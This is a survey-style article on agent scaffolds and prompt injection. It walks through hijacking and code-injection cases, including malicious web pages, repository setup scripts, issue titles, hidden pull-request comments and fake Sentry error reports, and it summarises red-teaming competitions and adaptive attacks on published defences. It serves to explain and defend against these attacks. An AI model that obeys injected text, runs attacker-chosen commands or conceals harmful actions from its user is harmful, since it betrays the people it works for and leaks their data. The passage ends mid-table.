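# Agent scaffolds that resist hijacking and code injection

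## What an agent scaffold is and what it means to hijack one

An agent scaffold (or harness) is the software around a language model that builds the model's input, runs the tool calls it outputs and returns the results to the model. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it needs a scaffold to turn part of its output into function calls that can read a calendar or send an email. The model, scaffold and tools together make up an AI agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic computing" for models that act on a person's behalf by calling tools in a loop, working from a task the person has stated in ordinary language.

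Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and they can take consequential actions while doing so. An attacker can sometimes control what an agent does next by planting text in an email or web page that it reads. Developers train models to resist such text, with partial success. Other work assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and changes the scaffold so that a fooled model can do little damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that the scaffold should treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program.

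### The control loop

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use the example of an assistant with access to an inbox and a calendar. The user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". An ordinary scaffold handles the request like this:

1. The scaffold starts a message history. It holds a system message, with the developer's standing instructions, and the user's message.
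2. The scaffold sends the history to the model, along with a description of each available tool and its parameters.
3. The model outputs a tool call: a structured request to read today's calendar. Nothing has happened to the calendar yet. The request is only text in a format that the scaffold can parse.
4. The scaffold runs the calendar function and appends the result to the history as a tool message.
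5. The scaffold sends the longer history back to the model, which now outputs a request to email John Doe with the schedule in the body.
6. The scaffold sends the email, appends the confirmation and queries the model again. This time the output is plain prose, so the scaffold shows it to the user and stops.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, reduce this cycle to an algorithm of a few lines. They split it into a loop and a *planner*. The planner is an ordinary function that takes its stored state and the latest message, and returns an updated state and one action. Only three actions exist:

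- **Query:** the loop sends a given history and list of tools to the model, and the model's output becomes the next message.
- **Make a call:** the loop runs a given function with given arguments. The function may change the outside world, and the text it returns becomes the next message.
- **Finish:** the loop hands a reply to the user and ends.

The simplest planner keeps the whole history as its state. It queries the model when the latest message is a user request or a tool result, makes the call when the latest message is a tool call, and finishes when the latest message is prose. It runs any call the model outputs, with any arguments, without checking it. Yet Costa and colleagues stress that the model can only request a call, and that the application determines whether to run it. A designer therefore has two obvious ways to intervene, by controlling what the planner puts into a query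 and which calls it makes.

### Hijacking and code injection

Suppose one entry in the user's calendar came from a stranger's invitation, and its description contains instructions aimed at the assistant. Step 4 copies those instructions into the history. The model's output in step 5 depends on everything in the history, so it may now be a request to send something else to someone else, and the simple planner would make that call just as it would make the correct one. This is *hijacking*, which means causing an agent to take actions the attacker chose instead of those the user wanted. The loop still runs as its developer wrote it, and no component has malfunctioned in the usual sense.

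*Code injection* means making the agent, or the machine it works on, run code that the attacker supplied or chose. Hijacking and code injection can each happen without the other, though people often confuse them.

Costa and colleagues describe a hijacking in which the attacker runs no code. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains instructions for the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent complies, it sends confidential mail outside the company using only the email functions it already had.

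SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, is code injection without a hijacked model, and most of the systems it targets contain no model. When a website pastes the username a visitor enters into a database command, an attacker can enter a fragment of a command instead of a name. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), noted in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this can expose or alter an entire database, or even let the attacker run code as the database server. An agent's tools can have the same flaw. If a tool builds its database commands by pasting text together, an attacker's command placed in a customer's name will run even when the model correctly copies the name from an email, as the user wanted.

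Agents that can launch programs are open to hijacking and code injection at once. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could get a desktop agent to download and start a program, as the software developer Simon Willison reported. The two attacks still need different defences. Isolating the code an agent runs would not have stopped the forwarded email, and restricting who may receive email would not have stopped the database command.

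### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Attackers usually hijack agents through *prompt injection*. *GreyZone* (2026) defines it as an attempt to redirect an agent through content that lacks the authority to issue the instructions it contains. Authority matters because an instruction that is legitimate from the user may be an attack when it comes from a stranger.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In *direct* prompt injection, the user's own input overrides the developer's system message. In *indirect* prompt injection, the instructions are in third-party data that the agent retrieves while it works, such as the stranger's calendar invitation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents with tools, because the user is the victim and may never see the text that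 caused the harm.

Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions of the two terms. A *jailbreak* tries to get past the safety filters built into the model itself, for instance to extract a dangerous recipe. Prompt injection attacks an application, and it requires that the application join trusted and untrusted text. A model that would never write the recipe may still forward the mailbox, because forwarding mail is a normal task. Some researchers also count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates text of higher authority.

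An agent should still follow some of the instructions it finds in what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue in a software project. It reads on the page that the issue depends on another one, and sensibly decides to summarise both. Tool documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour. The researchers argue that an attack differs from these cases in where the text that prompted the change came from and how far the change goes. Both are hard to judge from the text alone.

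### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

The scaffold stores the history as separate messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool). Before every query, software joins these messages into the single string that the model receives, with markers where the role changes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with ordinary programs, which take different kinds of input through isolated interfaces.

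Developers train models to use the markers to give system messages priority over user messages and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the markers determine how a model represents roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles, including the model's private reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same in every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening and found that the role it detected depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the markers. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning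 under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in user markers.

That detailed trace comes from one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. They also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where their measure of role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

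Databases once had a very similar problem, and engineers solved it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named prompt injection after SQL injection because of this similarity. In SQL injection, a vulnerable program pastes a user's text into a command and sends the result to the database as one string. The solution is the *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the value and sends the value separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills in the value, so no characters in the value can change that structure. Willison hoped for a model interface with the same split, with one field for instructions and others for data. One GPT-3 model already had separate fields, but injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that such parameterised prompts looked "extremely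 difficult, if not impossible" with current model architectures.

The obstacle is that natural language has no formal grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with SQL, whose formal grammar lets a parser separate command from value. The sentence "please forward this to accounts" could be an order to the agent or a line in a letter that the agent has to summarise. A parser can't tell which from the words, because the answer depends on who wrote them and for whom. Even a perfect parser would have to pass its result to a model that computes each next word from the whole string. Narisetty and colleagues draw a lesson from SQL injection and related attacks, such as cross-site scripting (where a web page runs a visitor's input as code): "detection lost and structure won". They conclude that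 if the structure cannot exist inside the model, it has to exist outside.

The NCSC has become more pessimistic about the comparison with SQL injection. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the agency suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". David C now calls the analogy dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix. David C argues that there is a good chance no one will ever mitigate prompt injection properly, because a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C prefers to think of the model as a *confused deputy*, the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language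 model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to use deterministic safeguards that do not rely on a model to limit what the system can do.

### Who is trusted and what the attacker wants

Most papers on agent defences share a threat model, a set of assumptions about whom to trust and what an attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues spell it out because, they argue, disagreements over whether a defence works are often about these assumptions. Only the system message and the user's own request are trusted. Untrusted content includes web pages, files, emails, tool results, saved memory and the output of other agents. The attacker writes the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system and its defences work, and can keep trying and adjusting, but does not control the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules.

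In the running example, the attacker is the stranger who sent the invitation and controls only one calendar entry. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, such an attacker might want to trigger tools without authorisation, extract protected data, distort the agent's reasoning or output, or exhaust its resources so that it stops being useful.

Threat models vary, and a guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind it do. Costa and colleagues also trust the tool descriptions, so an attack through a malicious description falls outside their model. They assume that the attacker can observe the effects of some tool calls. For example, the search terms in a public web search can leak secrets to anyone who sees the traffic. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes furthest and does not trust the model at all. It calls for blocking prohibited actions whether they result from an attack, an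 ordinary error or a fault introduced in training. Trusting the user's request is a weakness in every threat model, since people paste in text that they have not read closely.

### Attack success rate, utility and AgentDojo

Tests of defences measure two main quantities. *Attack success rate* is the share of test attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack present. Both are needed to judge a defence, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

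Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four work environments, each with its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals. Within each environment, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal, and each pair is one security case.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
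|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The attacker's text goes where an outsider could realistically write and where the agent will read while doing the user's task. When the agent stops, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see whether, for example, money moved or an email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

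They report three measures. *Benign utility* is the fraction of the 97 user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. *Utility under attack* is the fraction of the 629 cases in which the agent solves the user's task without any side effects from the attack. *Targeted attack success rate* is the fraction of the 629 cases in which the agent fulfils the attacker's goal.

In the original 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models failed at the attacker's task even after they began following the injected instructions. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's lack of capability. The utility checks are also flawed. Costa and colleagues tested a planner with no access to untrusted data, and it still passed tasks that depend on such data. Some checks were incomplete, the planner guessed some answers, and in a few tasks doing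 nothing counted as success.

The choice of attack matters at least as much. A tester fixes a *static* attack in advance, without regard to the defence, while an *adaptive* attack changes in response to the defended agent's behaviour. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, but Narisetty and colleagues found that most headline results for defences outside the model come from static attacks.

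AgentDojo has also grown, so totals differ between papers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings. Researchers still use the benchmark. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a model that screens tool calls before they run, uses it to measure both attack success and utility. It also tests on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and more open-ended, and whose third-party text includes instructions that help the agent do its job.

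## How attackers reach an agent

In the calendar example, the attacker could write only one entry in one calendar. Agents in daily use read from far more places, many of which accept text from strangers. We can compare attacks by where the attacker's text enters and what the agent then does.

Web pages and email are the obvious entry points, because anyone can publish a page or send a message. Coding agents also read repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's code. A repository comes with setup instructions, "issues" (bug reports and requests, which anyone can file on many public projects) and "pull requests" (proposed changes, each with a description). A less obvious entry point is telemetry, the error logs and measurements that software sends back to its developers. A stranger can sometimes choose the words in telemetry, even though it looks machine-made.

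An attack can end in an unwanted tool call, leaked data, or the attacker's code running on the user's machine. The last is usually the worst, since code running under a user's account can read that user's files and credentials. The entry point largely determines who can attack. The damage depends on the agent's tools, so the same planted text might make one agent misfile an email and let the attacker take over a computer through another.

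| Where the text enters | Case | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | AutoJack, June 2026 | Programs start on the user's machine | Demonstration |
| Email | Competition scenario, March 2026 | The agent hides an urgent message | Simulation |
| Repository setup files | 0DIN, June 2026 | The attacker gets a command line on the user's machine | Demonstration |
| Issue title | Cline, January 2026 | A bot runs a stranger's commands | Real attack |
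| Pull request description | Azure DevOps, July 2026 | Data leaks from other projects | Demonstration |
| Error report | Agentjacking, June 2026 | Attacker-chosen commands run on developers' machines | Researchers' test on real companies |

Outsiders can also write the plugins and tool descriptions that an agent loads, which need checks of their own.

### Web pages and email

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, an open-source interface for building prototype agents. A web page that the agent opened could reach a Model Context Protocol (MCP) service on the same computer and start any program there. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and outside services.

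The design error was to trust connections from the same computer. Many developer tools do this, on the assumption that such connections come from the computer's owner. An agent that opens strangers' web pages breaks this assumption, because content from those pages can then connect from the same computer. Microsoft's researchers reported the problem to the company's security response centre.

Email attacks can do harm even when the agent has much weaker tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. One of the messages is a marketing email with planted instructions. In a successful attack, the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Marking an email as read is a very minor tool call, but the user misses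 the deadline. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* mentions a separate test in which an email agent leaked keys to an Amazon cloud account.

### Repositories, issues and pull requests

In *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues studied prompt injection against code editors with built-in agents. They showed that malicious content in a repository could carry the injection. A successful attacker gains access to the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

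The same year, *Claude Code*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, described a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent of the same name. Attackers could use untrusted code or outside data to hijack the agent and make it send secrets, such as access keys, from the developer's machine to an outside server, using commands that ran without the user's approval. Anthropic fixed the flaw in early June 2025. The fix was comparatively easy because the flaw was a specific gap in the approval rules.

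*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-hunting programme for generative AI. Hall and Engelbrecht prepared a repository that contained no malicious code and asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent hit an error during setup and followed the advice in the error message, which led it to run one of the project's scripts. The script fetched a setting from outside the repository and executed it as a command. This gave the attacker a live command line under the developer's account, while the developer saw two lines of routine output.

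The agent followed the project's setup instructions, and the setup script ran whatever it received from the internet without checking it. Checking every file in the repository would not have revealed the attacker's command, and the attacker could replace that command at any time without touching the repository.

Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, but it involves very little hijacking, because the agent was trying to set up the project as the user wanted. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have run the same code, and running a stranger's setup script was dangerous long before coding agents existed. But when an agent does the setup, it removes the step where a cautious person might open the script and wonder why it executes something it has just downloaded.

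The demonstration covers one agent and gives no success rate. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* included no reply from Anthropic, and OffSeq's *0DIN*, a repost of the findings, reported no commitment from any vendor to change its product. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users everything a setup command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script fetches. Showing what the script fetches would be hard to do reliably, because an attacker could change the fetched text after the user had looked at it.

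An attack through an issue doesn't even require the victim to download anything. The makers of Cline, another coding agent, used a bot built on Claude Code to sort issues filed in their repository. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) explains that the bot started whenever any user opened an issue, read the issue's title as part of its prompt, and had permission to run shell commands. Anyone with an account could therefore make it run commands by writing a suitable title. Adnan Khan, who described the attack, traced a path from there to the production releases that Cline's users install.

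An attacker used this method against Cline. The personal blog astral100 dates the attacker's issue to 28 January 2026 and describes the result as one bot installing another. Such an attack can put at risk everyone who installs the software, including people who don't use an agent to read issues.

A vendor can build a defence and still miss a field, as Microsoft did with Azure DevOps, its service for hosting code and managing software projects. On 21 July 2026, researchers at Manifold Security published a proof of concept in which the attacker hides a comment in the description of a pull request. A human reviewer can't see the comment in a browser, but an agent that fetches the description receives it. *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by Secure.com, describes how the agent could then leak data from projects it should never have reached. The agent could reach them because it was using the developer's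 permissions, as Underhill (2026) notes in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*.

Microsoft had built guardrails against prompt injection into the MCP server that connects agents to Azure DevOps. Aviatrix, a security vendor, says the flaw arose because these guardrails did not cover pull request descriptions. Manifold confirmed that the attack worked on both Claude Code and Copilot's command-line version, so the weakness was not limited to one product. Microsoft had triaged the report but had not released a fix when Manifold published.

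### Agentjacking

Developers use Sentry, an error-tracking service, to collect crash reports from their websites and apps. A website's code has to contain a key that lets visitors' browsers submit these reports. The key is public by design and can't be used to read anything, but anyone who copies it can report an error that never happened.

Sentry also provides an MCP server so that a coding agent can fetch errors and fix them. In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) disclosed an attack that the company named *agentjacking*. Its researchers planted fake error reports containing a command formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent read the advice and ran the command on the developer's machine, with the developer's privileges. According to the researchers,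 Ron Bobrov, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the attack worked because Sentry accepts reports from anyone with the key and its MCP server hands them to agents as "trusted system output".

A successful attack could expose cloud passwords, access tokens for code repositories and the addresses of private projects. Muncaster (2026) reports in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and that the agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge the role of a text largely by its style, so they treat text styled as Sentry's guidance as guidance.

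Tenet Security reported an 85% success rate and found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. The second figure is a poor guide to how many organisations an attacker could hijack, because websites that use Sentry normally expose a key, and the attack also needs a developer who has connected a coding agent to Sentry and asks it to fix errors. The 85% is better evidence, since it comes from tests against more than 100 organisations. Tenet Security describes this as controlled testing, but the agents belonged to real companies. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, the test code ran at over 100 companies, one of them a technology firm in the Fortune 100. The people behind the attack were researchers, and there is no report of criminals using agentjacking.

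Tenet Security told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Instead, it added a filter that blocks one specific string, which an attacker can get around by changing the string. Sentry does have a point that the cause is hard to fix. Software fails in arbitrary ways, so error reports have to be able to contain arbitrary text, and no filter can reliably separate a helpful suggested fix from a harmful one. The Next Web points out that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk. Tenet Security concludes that the attack can only be caught in the agent as it runs. The company specialises in securing agents and has released a tool for this purpose, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the Sentry episode supports it.

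### Evidence of attacks in the wild

Most of what is publicly known about these attacks comes from researchers who built them as demonstrations. Apart from Cline, there are signs that other people are at least practising them. Microsoft found someone hiding instructions in issues on a copy of a major open-source documentation project, where an AI bot with broad permissions handled each new issue. Microsoft believes this person was using the copy to test which attacks worked before disclosing or exploiting them. The motive is typically unclear at this stage, because tests by researchers and criminals look much the same.

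The security company Check Point found that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). Nobody knows how many of these attempts worked, and the rise could also come from better detectors or from more agents reading more pages. Still, the figures are strong evidence that attackers have noticed the opportunity.

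### The 2026 red-teaming competition

Individual cases can't show how often attacks succeed or how models compare. The best public source on both is a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

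The organisers wrote 41 scenarios with help from the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Each scenario has an ordinary user task, one place where the attacker can write, and a harmful action the attacker must make the agent take. The harmful action is always close to the task. For example, the attacker might have to make a coding agent insert a backdoor (a hidden way in) when it should be fixing a bug.

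In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply did not reveal the attack to the user. Ordinary code checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. The grading model did not see the attacker's text, so an injection was less likely to fool it too.

Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts. They could try an attack, see how the agent responded, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rates below count every attempt, submitted or not, and leave out four scenarios from a preliminary round.

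| Setting | Scenarios designed | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (shopping, health care, finance and others) | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use (screenshots, mouse and keyboard) | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. These rates count only attacks in which the model both took the harmful action and concealed it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition, but participants saw only anonymised model names.

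More capable models weren't consistently easier or harder to attack, although in the original AgentDojo tests they tended to be easier. Across all 13 models, the correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who beats the strongest model can therefore expect to beat many weaker ones with the same text.

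Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the extra filters that many products use. Most models ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode, which seemed to help the one model tested both ways resist attacks.

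Calling these rates an upper bound is too strong, because they include every failed experiment on the way to a working attack, while a real attacker can experiment in private and send only the finished version. This probably explains much of the gap between the 85% success rate Tenet Security reported against coding agents and the competition's 2.51% for coding. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 0.5% of attempts but in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the second figure matters more for an attacker who needs a single success. The competition also left out attacks that unfold over several turns.

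The comparison between settings is shaky too. The coding scenarios drew on transcripts of real coding sessions, while many of the tool-use scenarios had a language model simulate the tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic transcripts resembled the models' safety training, which would make coding agents look safer here for reasons that have little to do with coding. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort was uneven. An organisation can't use these numbers to estimate how often its own agent will be hijacked, since that also depends on how many people try.

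### What the cases share

In each case, the agent had the permissions of the person or project it worked for and read text that an outsider could write. Nothing checked whether that text should lead to an action before the agent acted. Conventional security software was little help. In agentjacking, the agent appeared to firewalls and monitoring tools on the developer's machine as an authorised program, started by an authorised user, doing things it was allowed to do.

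Removing any one of these features would have stopped or limited the attack. A review agent with access to only one Azure DevOps project cannot leak data from other projects. If Cline's bot could label issues but not run commands, a hostile title could have made it mislabel an issue. If the coding agent had to stop before running a command it found in an error report, the developer would have had a chance to ask who wrote the command.

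## Why training and filtering give no guarantee

In most of these cases, the agent acted on hostile text because its model treated it as instructions. A developer can try to fix this by training the model to ignore such text or by removing it before the model reads it. The large AI companies do both, and their models have become much harder to hijack, but neither method guarantees that an attack will fail.

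### Defences that work on the model or its input

The simplest defences change only the prompt. *Spotlighting* puts markers around parts of the input so the model can tell trusted text from untrusted. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, in case the model has lost track of the request.

Developers train the model itself on many examples of injections, teaching it to carry on with the user's task. They may also teach it to rank messages by role, known as an *instruction hierarchy*.

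*Classifiers* are separate models, often small, that read the agent's input or output and block anything that looks like an attack. Some detectors instead check how a model behaves when given the suspect text. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from planted text, because the second run did not include the user's request.

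### The argument for enforcing security outside the model

The argument against relying on these defences has four steps:

1. The model has no enforceable boundary between instructions and data.
2. An attacker can adjust to whatever defence the developer installs.
3. A small failure rate grows when the attacker can keep trying.
4. So a guarantee has to come from outside the model.

Ye and colleagues found that models judge the role of a text mostly by its style, which is further evidence that the boundary is missing. This matters to security engineers, Christodorescu and colleagues explain, because every secure system depends on a *trusted computing base*, the part that an attacker must not be able to influence. One example is the hardware feature that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs anything stored there. If this protection worked only 99% of the time, attackers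 would look for the cases where it failed. Training a model never to do something gives this weaker kind of assurance, which holds with some probability that depends on the input and the context.

A model may still usually be able to tell an instruction from quoted text. Narisetty and colleagues say that defences inside the model offer "no guarantee", which is weaker than saying they always fail. They also cite tests in which existing attacks, unmodified, scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 against GPT-4o-mini, a model trained on an instruction hierarchy. That model is small and old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

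### Attackers who adapt

The best evidence that attackers can adjust is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

The researchers tested the defences under conditions that favoured the attacker. Depending on the test, the attacker could see the model's internal workings, its output scores or only its final answers. Against the classifiers, the automated attacker received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether they could break a defence, not how much computing power it would take. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

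| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% each |
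| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Trap | Every case tested |
| MELON | Trap | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten defend wholly or partly against prompt injection. The rates are not comparable across defences, because the researchers mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used. In the StruQ test, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. Comparing the rates with those for static attacks is more informative. On AgentDojo's static attacks, success against spotlighting and sandwiching was as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

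Classifiers failed because many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, with no obvious sign of hostility. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text, and more training data may not fix this problem.

Real attackers will often know less than these researchers did, but defenders can't rely on that for protection. Most attackers cannot see a classifier's confidence score, and some won't know which defence they face, but they can practise on their own copy of a commercial agent. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it. The human participants also had limited information and feedback, yet they collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

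The argument is weaker where it generalises from twelve broken defences to all possible ones. Nasr and colleagues say that training has given image classifiers meaningful robustness when developers generate fresh attacks throughout the training, though only against the kinds of attack used. The three training defences they broke relied on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attempt to train language models against fresh attacks. The company trained an automated attacker through self-play and used it to harden its models. This could make attacks much harder, but it still gives the developer a measured failure rate rather than a proof of security.

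### Repeated attempts

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark by Gray Swan for agents that use tools. Willison (2025) copied the figures from the company's chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Over the same range, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 92.0% for attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from 12.6% to 87.8% for attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The coding results come from a different test, although Narisetty and colleagues attribute the Opus figures to coding environments.

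If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, so the attempts are not independent, probably because some cases are much harder for the attacker and repeated attempts on them tend to fail. Of the cases where the first ten attempts failed, about 44% were breached in the next ninety, or roughly 0.65% per attempt. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker less than they would if they were independent, but a hundred attempts still raised the chance of success from about one in twenty to more than one in two.

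Anthropic's coding test used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the model:

| Model | Reasoning mode | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Extended | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extended | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 29.9% | 87.5% |

Independent attempts would have taken Opus from 0.3% to about 45%, so the correlation is even stronger here.

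None of these rates carries over directly to real attacks. Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that had already worked on several models, so the results overstate the danger of a typical single attempt. But nobody had tailored those attacks to Opus 4.5, and Anthropic expects that determined attackers with time to work on a specific weakness would do better.

A defence can pass a short test and still fail under a longer attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's system message and had an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed badly. When the researchers continued, input screening failed at round 39, and sandwiching, which lasted longest of the defences that relied on a model, failed at round 277. Each failure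 came suddenly after a long run of attempts that achieved little or nothing. The study tested whether a chatbot would leak secrets, not whether an agent could be hijacked. Swept AI, which sells security testing, co-wrote it.

An attacker can also spread attempts across many people. Anthropic points out that one injection on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it. If the injection works on one visit in a thousand and agents visit the page a million times, it will work about a thousand times.

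### How much newer models have improved

Resistance has improved a lot since Opus 4.5. The closest equivalent to the earlier series is in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, unofficial notes on Claude Mythos Preview, which give 0.1% after one attempt on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark and close to zero after a hundred. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Other recent figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Digital Applied (2026), ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

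| Model | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
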